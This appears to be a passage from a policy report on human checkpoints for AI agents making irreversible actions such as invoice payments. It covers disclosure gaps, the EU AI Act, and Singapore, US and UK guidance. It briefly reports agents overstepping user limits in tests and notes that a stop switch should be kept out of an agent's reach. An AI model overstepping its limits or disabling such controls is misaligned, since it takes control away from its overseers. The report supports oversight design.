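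The two methods work best together. The clerk approves a plan to pay only invoice 2291, up to €8,400, to the account used last time. The checkpoint allows actions within these limits and requires new approval if the account, the amount or the purpose changes. The company can also require a second approval for any irreversible payment above a set amount. Because the checkpoint relies on the limits, they need to be written well. In the tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, agents stopped overstepping once the request contained the user's limits, but those limits came from an answer key.

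### What outsiders can find out about these checks

Customers will often struggle to find out whether an agent has a well-placed checkpoint. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents and recorded which controls a reader could clearly identify.

| Control | Clear | Partly described | Unclear or absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
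| Where an action can still be stopped | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| Whether the checker is independent | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| How to undo or repair an effect | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| How an affected person can object | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Many documents mention human review without specifying when it happens, and a review after a payment is too late to stop it. The people affected may also have no way to object. For example, if an agent cancels a family's flights at one traveller's request, the others may never have seen the agent or approved anything.

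These numbers measure what is publicly documented, which may differ from the controls that exist. Of the 63 documents, 46 are research papers, whose authors had little reason to describe a complaints procedure. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents with plenty of technical detail. One person coded most of the material, and another might have separated "clear" from "partly described" differently, but the gap between 40 and 6 is too large to result mainly from coding. A company buying an agent should ask the vendor exactly when a person can stop an action.

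### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk AI systems". The Act classifies systems by their use, not by how much damage a single action can do. The high-risk category normally includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, even if they never move any money, as well as safety components of products such as machinery. An agent that pays supplier invoices would normally fall outside these rules, however large the payments.

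The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must be able to interrupt the system through a "stop" button and to "disregard, override or reverse the output", as Bengio and colleagues quote the Act. These measures should be proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

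Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance. The exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt from this rule. The power to reverse an output does not help once an irreversible action has taken effect, so effective oversight of such actions will in practice often need a checkpoint beforehand.

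These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the original Act's start dates from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment's preamble also says that software intended only for purposes such as user assistance, efficiency or automation is not a safety component, so many office agents will not count as high-risk on that ground.

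### Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom

Singapore's 2026 *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is voluntary, but it deals more directly with single actions. Under the framework, organisations should define the points at which an agent needs human approval, especially before sensitive actions. Bengio and colleagues list its four triggers: high stakes, irreversible effects, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. The payment to Marlow Paper is irreversible, so it would need approval even if nothing about it looked suspicious. In a case study of the agent OpenClaw, the Singaporean authority behind the framework also recommends running the stop switch separately from the agent, so that the agent can't disable it.

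The Australian Signals Directorate produced the main US and UK guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with two US agencies and the national cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the US agencies, announced it on 1 May. Its recommendations are not legal duties. It says that agents should by default stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and that an agent approved for low-risk work should not be able to move on to riskier work by itself. Its examples of actions that need human approval because errors would be serious include system resets and the deletion of critical records, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

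The agencies recommend approval by several agents for moderate stakes, and by a person as well for high stakes. Several agents may catch one another's random errors, but they add little protection if they use the same model and read the same records. They would all approve the payment to the forged account in the supplier register, and so would the person unless given evidence from outside the register.

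The agencies also recommend giving agents more freedom in stages and taking it away after failures. That would let a company focus its reviewers on new agents and unfamiliar tasks. But a record of success on small payments is weak evidence that an agent will handle large ones well, so the company should extend an agent's freedom separately for each kind of action.

### A person present or a person able to detect harm

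Singapore's framework and the joint guidance require a person to approve certain actions before they run. Article 14 mainly requires that the people in charge be able to notice a malfunction and intervene, but they need not approve every action. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lets government bodies choose between a person "in the loop", who takes part in decisions, and a person "on the loop", who watches and can step in. Someone who is only watching would be too late to stop a payment that has already left the bank. The agency also asks government bodies to make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk actions.

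None of these provisions sets a maximum miss rate for the people involved. A company could meet the wording of an approval rule by having a clerk click "approve" on every payment, even if the clerk missed nearly every fraud. Article 14 is harder to satisfy this way, since a clerk who never reads the requests can hardly be overseeing the system effectively. But it doesn't specify how a company should prove that its overseers can detect harm. The share of planted errors they catch at their normal workload, on their everyday screens, would be direct evidence.
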